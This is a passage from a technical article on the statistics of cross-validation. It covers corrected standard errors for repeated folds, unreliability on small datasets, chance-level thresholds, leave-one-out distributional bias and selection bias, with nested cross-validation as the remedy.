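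The usual interval is not always too narrow. O'Connell and Speiser show that the extra variance terms from retraining can be positive or negative, and that they vanish in large samples when the algorithm minimizes the same loss that the researcher reports. This happens, for example, when logistic regression is fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss. With the kernel smoother and the Brier score, the retraining terms made up 45 per cent of the leading part of the variance.

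### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a simple repair in 2003. They assumed that the correlation between the scores from two random splits equals the share of cases used for testing, which is 1/k for k folds. Putting that value into the variance formula, and allowing for the fact that s² within one dataset estimates only (1 − ρ)σ², gives

corrected standard error = s × √(1/(Rk) + 1/(k − 1)).

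If ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 fold accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.03, the naive standard error is 0.03/√100 = 0.003. The corrected one is 0.03 × √(0.01 + 0.111) = 0.0104, about three and a half times as large. More repeats would barely reduce it, because the term 1/(k − 1), here 0.111, keeps the corrected value from falling below 0.010.

The binomial rule for fold accuracies provides a quick check on both standard errors. At 90 per cent accuracy, folds of 100 cases have an expected standard deviation of 0.03, and ten such folds make a dataset of 1,000 cases. A fixed classifier tested once on 1,000 cases has a standard error of 0.0095, close to the corrected figure. The naive formula's standard error of 0.003 would require 10,000 cases, ten times the size of the dataset.

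The correction is a rule of thumb. Nadeau and Bengio designed it for independent random splits, so using it for repeated k-fold cross-validation is a further approximation. O'Connell and Speiser found that it is exact to a first approximation when the retraining terms vanish. Otherwise, it may be too large or too small.

### False significance from added repeats

A paired test of two algorithms on the same folds has the same weakness. If the algorithms are equally accurate in the population, one will still be slightly ahead on any given dataset by luck. Reshuffling does not remove that lead, but an uncorrected t-test divides it by a standard error that shrinks with every repeat.

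The simplest case is a pair of algorithms whose predictions, like those of A, never change with the shuffle. With ten folds, normally distributed differences and a 5 per cent significance level, the test should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The rate is roughly that with one repeat, but about 55 per cent with ten and about 85 per cent with 100, although the later repeats add no information. The Nadeau–Bengio correction lowers the rate for ten repeats to about 4 per cent. Algorithms whose predictions vary with the shuffle will have different rates, but the uncorrected test's false positive rate still rises with more repeats.

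Vanwinckelen and Blockeel recall that Thomas Dietterich showed in 1998 that such comparisons can produce very high rates of false positives, and that the paired tests he examined fell out of favour as a result. They suspected that fewer researchers understood why, since researchers kept building confidence intervals from repeated cross-validation.

Repeating a comparison is useful because it makes the verdict depend less on how the data were shuffled. Two researchers with the same data and the same test can reach different verdicts if they shuffle differently. In 2004, Remco Bouckaert and Eibe Frank studied how the number of repeats affects this kind of replicability. Repeats can't make an uncorrected test valid, because the researchers may agree on the same false result.

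Repeats also add little power to a significance test within one run. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that cross-validation with many splits ranked algorithms correctly more reliably than a single split. But a significance test within one run detected the differences far less often, and more splits did not raise its detection rate at their sample sizes.

### The case for many splits

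The same paper contains the strongest recent argument for repetition. Eve and colleagues asked how much larger a single test set would have to be to give as steady a result as many splits of the same data. In their main simulation, they trained each algorithm on 1,000 cases to predict a number and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent of the dataset. With 200 random splits, the result for ridge regression, a penalized linear method, was as steady as one from a single test set 4.8 times as large. The multiple was 4.9 for an ensemble of randomized trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that combines randomly generated features. On images of lymph-node tissue and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it reached about 11 after only 20 splits.

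These gains are measured against one 20 per cent hold-out. A single repeat of five-fold cross-validation tests every case, which already means five times as many test cases. Eve and colleagues derive an approximation that makes the comparison easier. If t is the share of cases used for testing, and c is the correlation between the errors of two fitted models on the same test cases, then

gain after S splits ≈ S / [1 + (S − 1)tc].

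For a perfectly stable algorithm, c is 1. With t = 0.2 and 200 splits, the gain is then 4.9, almost exactly the gain reported for ridge regression and the tree ensemble. For these algorithms, 200 random splits did little more than test every case equally often. The gains of 10 and 15 imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, so retraining often changed which cases the model got wrong. Those algorithms resemble B, and many repeats do improve the estimate for them.

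The measure also leaves out part of the uncertainty. Eve and colleagues took each split's score and subtracted the true error of the model that produced it, which they measured on a large separate set. This removes what they call training instability, the variation in true performance between models trained on different data. A laboratory with an unlucky dataset may get worse models in every split, so a 15-fold gain on this measure does not make the overall standard error √15 times smaller.

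O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with the Brier score shows how the findings are related. They measured the variance for ten random hold-outs and for one repeat of ten-fold cross-validation, and the other rows follow from their figures. Every design uses 225 of the 250 cases for training.

| Design | Variance (× 10⁻⁴) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One random hold-out of 25 cases | 6.05 | 0.0246 |
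| Ten random hold-outs of 25 cases | 1.52 | 0.0123 |
| One repeat of ten-fold cross-validation | 1.020 | 0.01010 |
| Ten repeats | 1.011 | 0.01006 |
| Unlimited repeats | 1.010 | 0.01005 |

Ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation give a score with one sixth the variance of a score from a single hold-out. The first repeat accounts for nearly all of this reduction, and the other nine lower the standard error by less than 0.5%. Ten random hold-outs take as many training runs as one repeat, but their average has 50% more variance because, by chance, they test some cases several times and others never.

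Repetition also helps catch occasional training failures, a benefit that variances do not capture well. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 Yelp reviews, XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher on a single split. But some of its training runs failed badly, and BERT's average was slightly higher. BERT scored higher in 24 per cent of comparisons based on a single split and in 56 per cent of those based on 20 splits. A comparison of the algorithms' averages has to count the failures, and a single split will usually miss them.

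A researcher can choose R by comparing the split noise in the overall average with the standard error from testing on a limited number of cases. In the invented example of 100 cases from the first section, three repeats averaged 0.88, 0.86 and 0.89, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ten repeats would reduce the split noise in the overall average to about 0.5 points. Even a fixed classifier tested on 100 cases has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so there is little reason to run 100 repeats. An unstable algorithm on a large dataset could justify more repeats. Eve and colleagues suggest measuring, after three to five random splits, how closely pairs of models agree in their errors on the cases both were tested on, and stopping if the agreement is high.

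### How many folds?

O'Connell and Speiser argue that textbooks are generally wrong to treat the number of folds as a compromise between bias and variance. In the textbook account, more folds reduce bias because each training set is larger, but the training sets also overlap more. This overlap is supposed to make the results more correlated and their average more variable, with leave-one-out the worst.

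The main part of the variance does not depend on k. Overlap between the training sets makes the results covary, but with any number of folds, each repeat tests every case once and uses every case equally often for training, and the covariances add up to the same total to a first approximation. Split noise adds to the variance, except in leave-one-out, which has none for measures averaged over cases. In the Brier-score simulation, the variance fell from 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ with two folds to 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ with five, 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ with ten and 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ with leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that leave-one-out generally has the lowest variance of any k-fold scheme, provided that the sampling variance does not increase as the training sets get larger. Under one more condition, a fixed number of training runs is better used on a single repeat with many folds than on several repeats with few.

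The AUC is an exception because, with more folds, each fold contains fewer pairs of a positive and a negative case, and a fold with one case contains none. Five folds gave a slightly lower variance than ten at all three sample sizes tested. Leave-pair-out avoids the problem by holding out one positive and one negative case at a time, but it needs a training run for every such pair. An alternative that needs fewer training runs is to divide the positives and the negatives separately into k folds and hold out each combination of a positive fold and a negative fold, which takes k² runs.

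Their condition on the sampling variance fails for the majority algorithm, which always predicts the more common class in its training set. In a sample of 100 cases with 50 in each class, leaving out a positive case leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative" and is wrong. Leaving out a negative case causes the opposite error, so the leave-one-out accuracy is zero, although the true accuracy in a balanced population is 50 per cent. About 8 per cent of samples of 100 from such a population are split exactly evenly. Those samples alone give the estimate a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points across all samples.

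Nachum and colleagues use this algorithm to show that no number of folds is best for every algorithm. With three folds, the mean squared error of its cross-validation estimate already shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best possible rate, while another algorithm, which learns linear functions, does best with as many folds as possible. They also prove that, for any algorithm that minimizes its training error, there are populations where the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of the order of √k/n. For leave-one-out, where k = n, this bound becomes 1/√n, which is far larger than the error from a separate test set of n cases.

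This bound applies to the least favourable population, whereas O'Connell and Speiser describe algorithms that change smoothly as cases are added or removed, and they used such an algorithm in their main simulation. Decision trees, which Kohavi used when he recommended ten folds, are much less smooth. For a stable algorithm, leave-one-out is a sound choice if the researcher has enough computing time for n training runs. Otherwise ten folds are nearly as good, since moving from ten folds to leave-one-out reduced the standard error by only about 0.5 per cent in the simulation. With five folds, the added bias usually does more harm than the added variance.

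### Current ways to calculate an interval

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods for computing confidence intervals for a model's error. They found proofs of validity for only a few, and none of them covered the final classifier or the average classifier trained on all n cases.

The simplest confidence interval uses the standard deviation of the n out-of-fold errors divided by √n as its standard error. Bayle and colleagues proved that, under their stability conditions, this interval is valid in large samples for the average accuracy of the k classifiers trained in that run. It does not account for how those classifiers compare with others the algorithm might have produced. In 2020, Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou developed an interval for the average accuracy over training sets. Their method runs cross-validation on half the data, then reruns it once for each case in the other half,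 with that case swapped in, to measure how much the score changes. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the original formula lacked a factor of 1/√2, which made its intervals about 1.4 times too wide.

Bates and colleagues instead tried to estimate the performance of the final classifier. Their method, nested cross-validation, is different from the tuning procedure of the same name.

1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate on the other k − 1 folds.
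2. Train a classifier on all of those k − 1 folds and test it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results. On average this equals the squared error of the cross-validated score plus the noise from testing on a single fold.
4. Estimate that noise from the spread of errors within the fold, and subtract it.
5. Average over all folds and many shuffles, then rescale slightly for the full sample size.

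Their simulations used 200 shuffles. For logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 variables, the usual 90 per cent intervals missed the final classifier's error 14 to 18 per cent of the time, and the new ones missed it 5 to 8 per cent of the time. With 90 cases and 1,000 variables, the rates were 28 per cent for the usual intervals and 13 per cent for the new ones. The new intervals were 1.2 to 1.8 times as wide as the usual ones in these classification examples.

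Another option, which O'Connell and Speiser attribute to Cai and colleagues (2025), applies a weighted bootstrap to the whole cross-validation procedure. It includes the effect of retraining but needs thousands of training runs. The table shows how much computation each method needs for 1,000 cases and ten folds.

| Method | Training runs | Accuracy it aims to cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
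| Out-of-fold errors (Bayle and colleagues) | 10 | Average of the ten classifiers in the run | Leaves out variation from retraining |
| Corrected t interval (Nadeau and Bengio) | 1 per split | Not formally specified | Assumes a value for the correlation |
| Replacing one case at a time (Austern and Zhou) | 5,020 | Average over training sets of 900 | Cost |
| Nested scheme (Bates and colleagues) | 20,000 | Final classifier | Cost; no proof of coverage |
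| Weighted bootstrap (Cai and colleagues) | Thousands | Average over training sets | Cost |

None of these was designed for repeated k-fold cross-validation with an ordinary number of folds. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues knew of only one existing method for repeated cross-validation, Dietterich's, which requires five repeats of two folds. They therefore extended Austern and Zhou's approach, but the extended method takes about 50,000 training runs for ten repeats of ten folds on 1,000 cases.

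A compromise that takes less computation is to report the average over all repeats but keep the interval as wide as it would be for a single repeat. In Vanwinckelen and Blockeel's results, intervals of that width centred on the averages from 30 repeats would have covered the true accuracy in 31 of the 36 comparisons. The intervals from a single repeat covered it in 29, and the intervals that narrowed with repetition covered it in seven.

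## How reliable is cross-validation on a small dataset?

If one repeat of cross-validation classifies 40 of 50 cases correctly, the estimated accuracy is 80 per cent, but a true accuracy of 70 or 88 per cent would also fit that result. The Wilson interval gives the range of plausible values. It contains every accuracy A for which the observed score p lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p − A| ≤ 1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n).

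When 40 of 50 predictions are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. This calculation treats the 50 results as independent tests of one fixed classifier. Cross-validation trains a different classifier for each fold, and retraining usually adds some uncertainty, so the real interval is normally wider.

Repeating cross-validation barely helps, because it removes only the noise from how the data are split. Counting the 500 predictions from ten repeats as 500 cases would narrow the interval to 76–83 per cent, but the dataset still contains only 50 people. The same mistake can happen when each person has several measurements. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which still count as 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. *Predicting Working Memory in Healthy Older Adults*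 avoided this by combining 7,450 audio recordings into one row for each of its 98 participants.

### Error bars at typical sample sizes

Samples of this size are common in brain imaging. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compiled the sample sizes of 642 studies and found a median of 89. He also examined how far cross-validated accuracy differed from accuracy on separate data. In an experiment on real brain recordings, he and his colleagues had cross-validated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The cross-validated score was at least ten percentage points too high about 5 per cent of the time, and at least ten points too low just as often.

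He found errors of similar size when he simulated datasets of 100 cases and tested a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Sampling error alone, without any retraining, would give a margin of about seven percentage points. The table compares his rule of thumb with Wilson intervals for an observed accuracy of 80 per cent.

| Cases | Correct | 95% Wilson interval | Varoquaux's 90% margin |
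|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% | ±15 points |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 240 | 75–84% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% | ±3 points |

Varoquaux's margins are wider than the Wilson intervals, even though his cover 90 per cent of outcomes instead of 95. He warns that correlated cases or very unstable classifiers can make the errors even larger.

Researchers in genetics had met the problem earlier. In *Is cross-validation valid for small-sample microarray classification?*, Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2004) noted that researchers were building classifiers from very small samples of microarray data, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and that most papers relied on cross-validation to estimate the error. Their simulations showed that cross-validation had little bias but so much variance that a single estimate from a small sample was unreliable. Isaksson,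 Wallman and colleagues (2008) extended the warning to the bootstrap in *Cross-validation and bootstrapping are unreliable in a small sample classification*.

The precision of an AUC depends heavily on the size of the rarer class, so a large total number of cases can make the estimate seem more precise than it is. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) reanalysed a large comparison of methods for predicting whether chemical compounds are biologically active. One dataset had 100 compounds, but only ten were inactive, and the three folds contained three, one and six of these inactive compounds. In the fold with three, a neural network had an AUC of 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.94. Yet the standard error calculated from the AUCs of the three folds was only 0.05.

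### How high can guessing score?

With two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time on average, but it can score much higher on a small sample. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 datasets of random noise and divided the cases into two classes at random. They ran ten-fold cross-validation with three types of classifier on between 24 and 500 cases. With fewer than 100 cases, accuracy sometimes reached 70 per cent by chance.

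High accuracy on a small dataset can occur by chance. In a binomial calculation, someone who tosses a coin for each of 24 cases gets more than 70 per cent right in about 3 per cent of attempts. With 100 cases, this happens less than once in 10,000 attempts. Combrisson and Jerbi also tried repeating cross-validation five and 20 times, which barely changed how much the results varied between datasets.

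Results were similar for real brain recordings made before the participants saw the stimulus, when the recordings could not yet contain information about it.

Combrisson and Jerbi therefore recommend comparing accuracy with a threshold that depends on the sample size. The probability that guessing gets at least z of n cases right is

P(z or more) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i = z, …, n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With 40 cases, for example, guessing gets 26 or more right about 4 per cent of the time. To be significant at the level shown, an accuracy has to exceed the figure in the table.

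| Cases | 5% level | 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57.0% |

These thresholds are slightly too lenient for cross-validation, because its results are not fully independent. In the noise simulations, permutation tests gave similar but somewhat stricter thresholds. Combrisson and Jerbi cite other work in which the binomial formula was noticeably wrong below 100 cases, so a permutation test is safer for datasets that small.

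A score below the threshold doesn't rule out a real effect. With 40 cases, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60 per cent will pass the 5 per cent significance threshold only about a third of the time. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* similarly reports that, in small samples of brain scans, cross-validation could barely distinguish an effect that explained 3.6 per cent of the variance from no effect.

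### Why small studies often report higher accuracy

Published accuracy often falls as sample size rises, even though more training data should produce better classifiers. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) covers 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median sample size of 80. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half the variation in accuracy.

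Chance errors raise and lower scores equally, so they can't produce this pattern unless high scores are more likely to be published. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, showed how much scores vary by chance, and so how much selective publication could inflate the published ones. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression. A classifier trained and tested on the full dataset was 61 per cent accurate. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from four to 150 people and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample.

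In samples of 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10 to 95 per cent, and it was at least 70 per cent in 13 per cent of samples. In samples of 100 people, it ranged from 35 to 81 per cent, and only 2 per cent of samples reached 70 per cent. If 100 teams each scanned 20 people and published only accuracies of at least 70 per cent, about 13 papers would appear, and all would overstate the accuracy. If each team scanned 100 people, about two would appear.

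Flint and colleagues also separated the effects of small training sets from those of small test sets. They trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of 20, and its accuracy ranged from 35 to 95 per cent. When they trained classifiers on groups of 20 and tested them on 300 people, accuracy ranged from 32 to 69 per cent. Small training sets sometimes produced poor classifiers, but the very high scores came from small test sets.

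There is good evidence of a publication filter in psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Scheel and colleagues' comparison of standard papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96 per cent of the standard papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. In machine learning, researchers can further inflate reported performance by trying several methods on the same folds and reporting the best result.

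Selective publication is probably not the whole explanation. Large studies often combine several hospitals and scanners, which can make the task harder. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), an audit of clinical prediction studies, adds that some small datasets may involve easier tasks or more informative measurements. These differences can affect a correlation across published papers, but not Flint and colleagues' experiment, which drew every sample from the same pool of scans.

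The pattern also varies between fields. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, found a much weaker correlation of −0.22 across 209 studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, a meta-analysis of studies on detecting deposits in the neck arteries, found the opposite pattern, with a pooled AUC of 0.97 for studies with at least 200 cases and 0.91 for smaller ones.

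### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Small samples can also produce scores that are systematically too low. Removing a positive case for testing leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, and removing a negative case leaves slightly more. If a dataset has P positives among n cases, the share of positives in a leave-one-out training set is

(P − 1) / (n − 1) when the held-out case is positive, and

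P / (n − 1) when it is negative.

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, leaving out one example gives its class 49/99 of the training set and the other class 50/99. This is why the majority algorithm in the previous section, which always predicts the more common class in its training set, had a leave-one-out accuracy of zero on such a dataset instead of 50 per cent.

Using ten random folds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a fold contains six positives and four negatives, the training set has 44 positives and 46 negatives, so the algorithm predicts "negative" and gets only four of the ten cases right. Averaged over all possible shuffles, its accuracy is about 38 per cent, and more repeats only bring the score closer to that wrong value. With stratified folds of five positives and five negatives, either prediction is right half the time, so the accuracy is exactly 50 per cent.

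This doesn't contradict the earlier result that cross-validated accuracy is right on average for the training size used. If researchers sample people at random, the class counts vary, and the majority algorithm scores above 50 per cent on datasets with unequal classes, which offsets its zeros on balanced ones. But many medical studies recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so all their datasets are balanced and the error does not average out.

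The AUC is affected even when the classes are unequal. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each classifier scores only one case, so researchers have to pool scores from different classifiers to calculate an AUC. Suppose an algorithm finds no pattern and gives each case a score equal to the share of positives in its training set. Leaving out a positive case lowers that share, so every positive case scores lower than every negative one, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

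Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this effect distributional bias and show that it also affects ordinary classifiers. They ran leave-one-out cross-validation on random data, where the AUC should average 0.5. Regularized logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression was affected more because, with no signal in the data, its predictions stayed closer to the average of the training labels.

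They correct this by removing one more training case, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out case. In the example with 50 cases in each class, every training set then has 49 positives and 49 negatives. Austin and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases, and the median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were smaller when they reanalysed published medical studies. For predicting side effects of cancer immunotherapy, for example, the AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.833.

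Exact stratification also solves the problem, but only when each class divides evenly among the folds. Folds of five examples can match a dataset with 20 per cent positives but not one with 10 per cent. Another apparent solution, rescaling each classifier's scores by its training predictions, can inflate results. On random data with very unequal classes, it gave a one-nearest-neighbour classifier AUCs above 0.8.

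The bias can also lead a researcher to choose a needlessly complex model. Stronger regularization keeps predictions closer to the training average, and leave-one-out penalizes such predictions more.

### What to do with a small dataset

Small datasets are still common. In November 2026, Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning datasets, had fewer than 1,000 cases. Most of the 25 studies that Walle and Bargshady (2026) reviewed in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* had fewer than 100 participants.

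The most direct remedy is to test on more people. For a 95 per cent margin of ±w around an expected accuracy A, the number of independent test cases needed is roughly

n = 3.84 × A(1 − A) / w².

Estimating an accuracy of 80 per cent to within ten percentage points takes about 60 cases, to within five points about 250, and to within three points about 680. These are minimums for testing a model, and training one may need more. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes pmsims, an R package for planning the size of such studies.

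Some of the extra test cases can come from other research groups. Flint and colleagues suggest publishing the fitted classifier so that these groups can test it on their own patients without sharing private data.

If more data are not available, the paper can at least report the number of independent people and the number in the rarer class, with a confidence interval based on the number of people, not the number of predictions. The Wilson interval is a reasonable minimum for accuracy. For 24 correct results out of 30, it runs from 63 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre classifier from a very good one.

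A simple model with few settings, fixed in advance, usually varies less from one training set to another and leaves fewer choices to tune on scarce data, but it doesn't reduce the error from testing on few people. Researchers who use a strongly regularized model should prefer stratified folds or rebalanced leave-one-out over ordinary leave-one-out, which could make the model look worse than it is.

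Pooling data from several studies gives a larger but more varied sample. Varoquaux argues that this is often worth it, because a classifier that works only for one narrowly selected group has little clinical value. He cites a study of autism, a condition that varies greatly between people, in which combining brain scans from many sites improved predictions.

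## What happens when the same folds choose the model and report its accuracy?

Researchers usually cross-validate many configurations (combinations of algorithm, variables and settings) and keep the one with the highest score. That score usually overestimates its accuracy on new cases, because the winning configuration is often both good and lucky on the cases used to choose it.

### Why the best score is partly luck

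Suppose a dataset has 100 cases in two equal classes, and the measurements have nothing to do with the classes. Every configuration then has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. If the cases count as independent tests, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 independent configurations,

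expected best score ≈ 0.50 + 2.25 × 0.05 = 0.61.

Each of the 50 scores is an unbiased estimate. Bias appears only when the researcher picks the highest score and reports it as if it were the only one. The table gives the expected best score for other combinations, again assuming no signal and independent configurations.

| Cases | 10 configurations | 50 configurations | 1,000 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
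| 100 | 57.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 51.1% | 51.6% |

The same thing happens when there is a signal. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 86 per cent, the best of them will score 91.2 per cent on average in independent tests of 200 cases.

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short general proof. If s₁, …, s_C are the scores of C configurations, then

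E[max(s₁, …, s_C)] ≥ max(E[s₁], …, E[s_C]).

The two sides are equal only if the same configuration comes first on every dataset. If one configuration is far better than the rest, it comes first without luck, so its score is hardly biased.

Real configurations are not independent either. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) points out that their scores are usually positively correlated, because every candidate faces the same held-out cases. An easy set of cases raises all the scores together and gives no candidate an advantage. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess shrinks to

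√(1 − ρ) × 2.25 × standard error

for 50 configurations. With ρ = 0.8, the expected best score in the first example falls from 61 to 55 per cent. Fifty slightly different penalties on the same model may behave like only a handful of separate attempts.

### What repetition removes

Averaging over repeats reduces split noise but not sampling variance, so the best score still partly reflects luck. If each configuration made the same predictions in every repeat, as Algorithm A did, the expected best score would still be 61 per cent after ten repeats. If retraining changed all the predictions at random, ten repeats would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and the expected best score to about 54 per cent. Many real algorithms are closer to the first case, because a chance association between a measurement and the classes is in the dataset itself and remains however the data are split.

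Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, gives a simple example. Suppose the outcomes scatter around a true mean of zero. One model always predicts zero, and another predicts the average of its training cases. The first is the better model, but the second can win in cross-validation if the training and test cases happen to lie on the same side of zero. With leave-one-out and normally distributed outcomes, this happens on about 16 per cent of large datasets, even though leave-one-out has no split noise. Lei notes that the probability doesn't vanish for any number of folds. He proposes testing which candidates the data can't distinguish from the best and keeping all of them. The researcher can then choose the simplest.

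Repeating cross-validation does make the choice of model more stable. In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) ran ten-fold cross-validation on 50 different shuffles of the data, each time choosing the number of components in a regression model for the toxicity of 322 chemical compounds. The number chosen ranged from 10 to 15, and the most common choice, 13, came up 23 times. Choosing by the average over all the shuffles avoids depending on any one of them, but the chosen model's score still tends to be too optimistic because the model was selected for having the best score.

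### Tuned classifiers on data with no signal

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured the bias with simulated gene data. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with two classes of 20 people and 6,000 gene measurements per person. No gene differed between the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50 per cent.

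They tuned two kinds of classifier. Shrunken centroids pulls the average profiles of both classes towards the overall mean, then assigns each person to the class with the nearest profile. They chose the amount of pull by ten-fold cross-validation. A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They tuned two of its settings by leave-one-out cross-validation and selected its three genes afresh in every training set, so that choice did not add bias.

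The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8 per cent for shrunken centroids and 41.7 per cent for the support vector machine. On 20,000 new cases, both were wrong half the time. For shrunken centroids, the lowest cross-validated error was below 30 per cent in 18.5 per cent of the datasets. A researcher with one of those datasets could have tuned a single setting and reported an accuracy above 70 per cent on pure noise.

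Varma and Simon then used nested cross-validation, repeating the tuning inside each training set of an outer leave-one-out loop. The estimated error for shrunken centroids rose to 54.2 per cent and was no longer optimistic. In a second simulation, where ten of the genes did differ between the classes, nested cross-validation estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3 per cent, compared with a true error of 32.0 per cent.

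They attribute both overestimates to training on 39 people instead of 40. That can't explain the 54.2 per cent, because a classifier trained on noise has a true error of 50 per cent whatever the size of its training set. A more likely cause is the distributional bias described in the previous section. Leaving one person out makes the average of that person's class slightly noisier than the average of the other class, so it tends to lie farther from the person left out.

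### When tuning makes the classifier worse

Selecting a model by its cross-validated score can produce a worse classifier as well as a misleading score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that a researcher can overfit the cross-validated score just as an algorithm overfits its training cases. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its error in four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample.

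They found the same effect on 13 benchmark datasets. One version of their classifier had a single setting for how quickly the influence of a training case fades with distance, and another had a separate setting for each variable. The second version was significantly worse on most of the datasets, even though it could reproduce anything the first could do and so would have been at least as good with perfect tuning. On the heart disease data, its test error was 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the simpler version, although its cross-validated squared error was lower.

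Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias in the reported score, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. They tuned once on the whole dataset, then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed, and compared the result with tuning afresh inside each training set. Tuning once on the whole dataset gave a lower reported error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points.

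Differences between good algorithms are often smaller than a bias of one point. The largest bias was on the breast cancer data, where three properly tuned classifiers had errors within 0.3 points of one another. The bias also affects some algorithms more than others. A separate test examined another shortcut, tuning on a few training sets and reusing the median settings everywhere. This lowered the apparent error on the heart data by 1.0 points for one algorithm and 0.3 for another. A biased comparison can therefore favour the algorithm that is more prone to overfitting its settings.

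### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation keeps the cases that choose a configuration apart from the cases that score it.

1. Cut the dataset into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate every configuration on the remaining cases only. This is the inner loop.
3. Train the winning configuration on all of those remaining cases, and test it once on the outer fold.
4. Do the same for every other outer fold, and average the outer results.
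5. To build the final classifier, run the tuning of step 2 on the whole dataset and train the winner on every case.

With K₁ outer folds, K₂ inner folds and C configurations, steps 1 to 4 take

K₁ × (K₂ × C + 1)

training runs. Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 configurations take 1,010 runs, and ten repeats take 10,100. The cost grows quickly with the number of settings. Baygin and colleagues give the example of five settings with four values each, which make 1,024 combinations and 51,210 runs. Trying 100 combinations chosen at random would take 5,010.

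Nested cross-validation estimates the accuracy of the whole learning algorithm, including tuning, when it is trained on as much data as each outer training set contains. The estimate doesn't describe any one configuration, and tuning may well select different configurations in different outer folds. If it does, the selection is unstable, but the estimate is still valid.

Nested cross-validation prevents selection bias only for choices made in the inner loop. A researcher who runs it separately for 12 algorithms and reports the best outer score has used the outer folds to choose the algorithm, so that score is biased toward optimism. The choice of algorithm belongs in the inner loop with the other settings. Nesting adds little if the researcher fixed the algorithm and settings before seeing the data, or has a large test set that nobody has used.

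Nested cross-validation also does not reduce sampling variance. Krstajic and colleagues repeated it 50 times on 79 compounds to predict which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The estimated error ranged from about 13 to 23 per cent, depending only on how the compounds were split. They interpreted this as the range in which the model's error on a large sample may lie, but it reflects only the variation between splits. Even for a fixed classifier, an error of 18 per cent on 79 cases has a Wilson interval of about 11 to 28 per cent.

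### A cheaper correction

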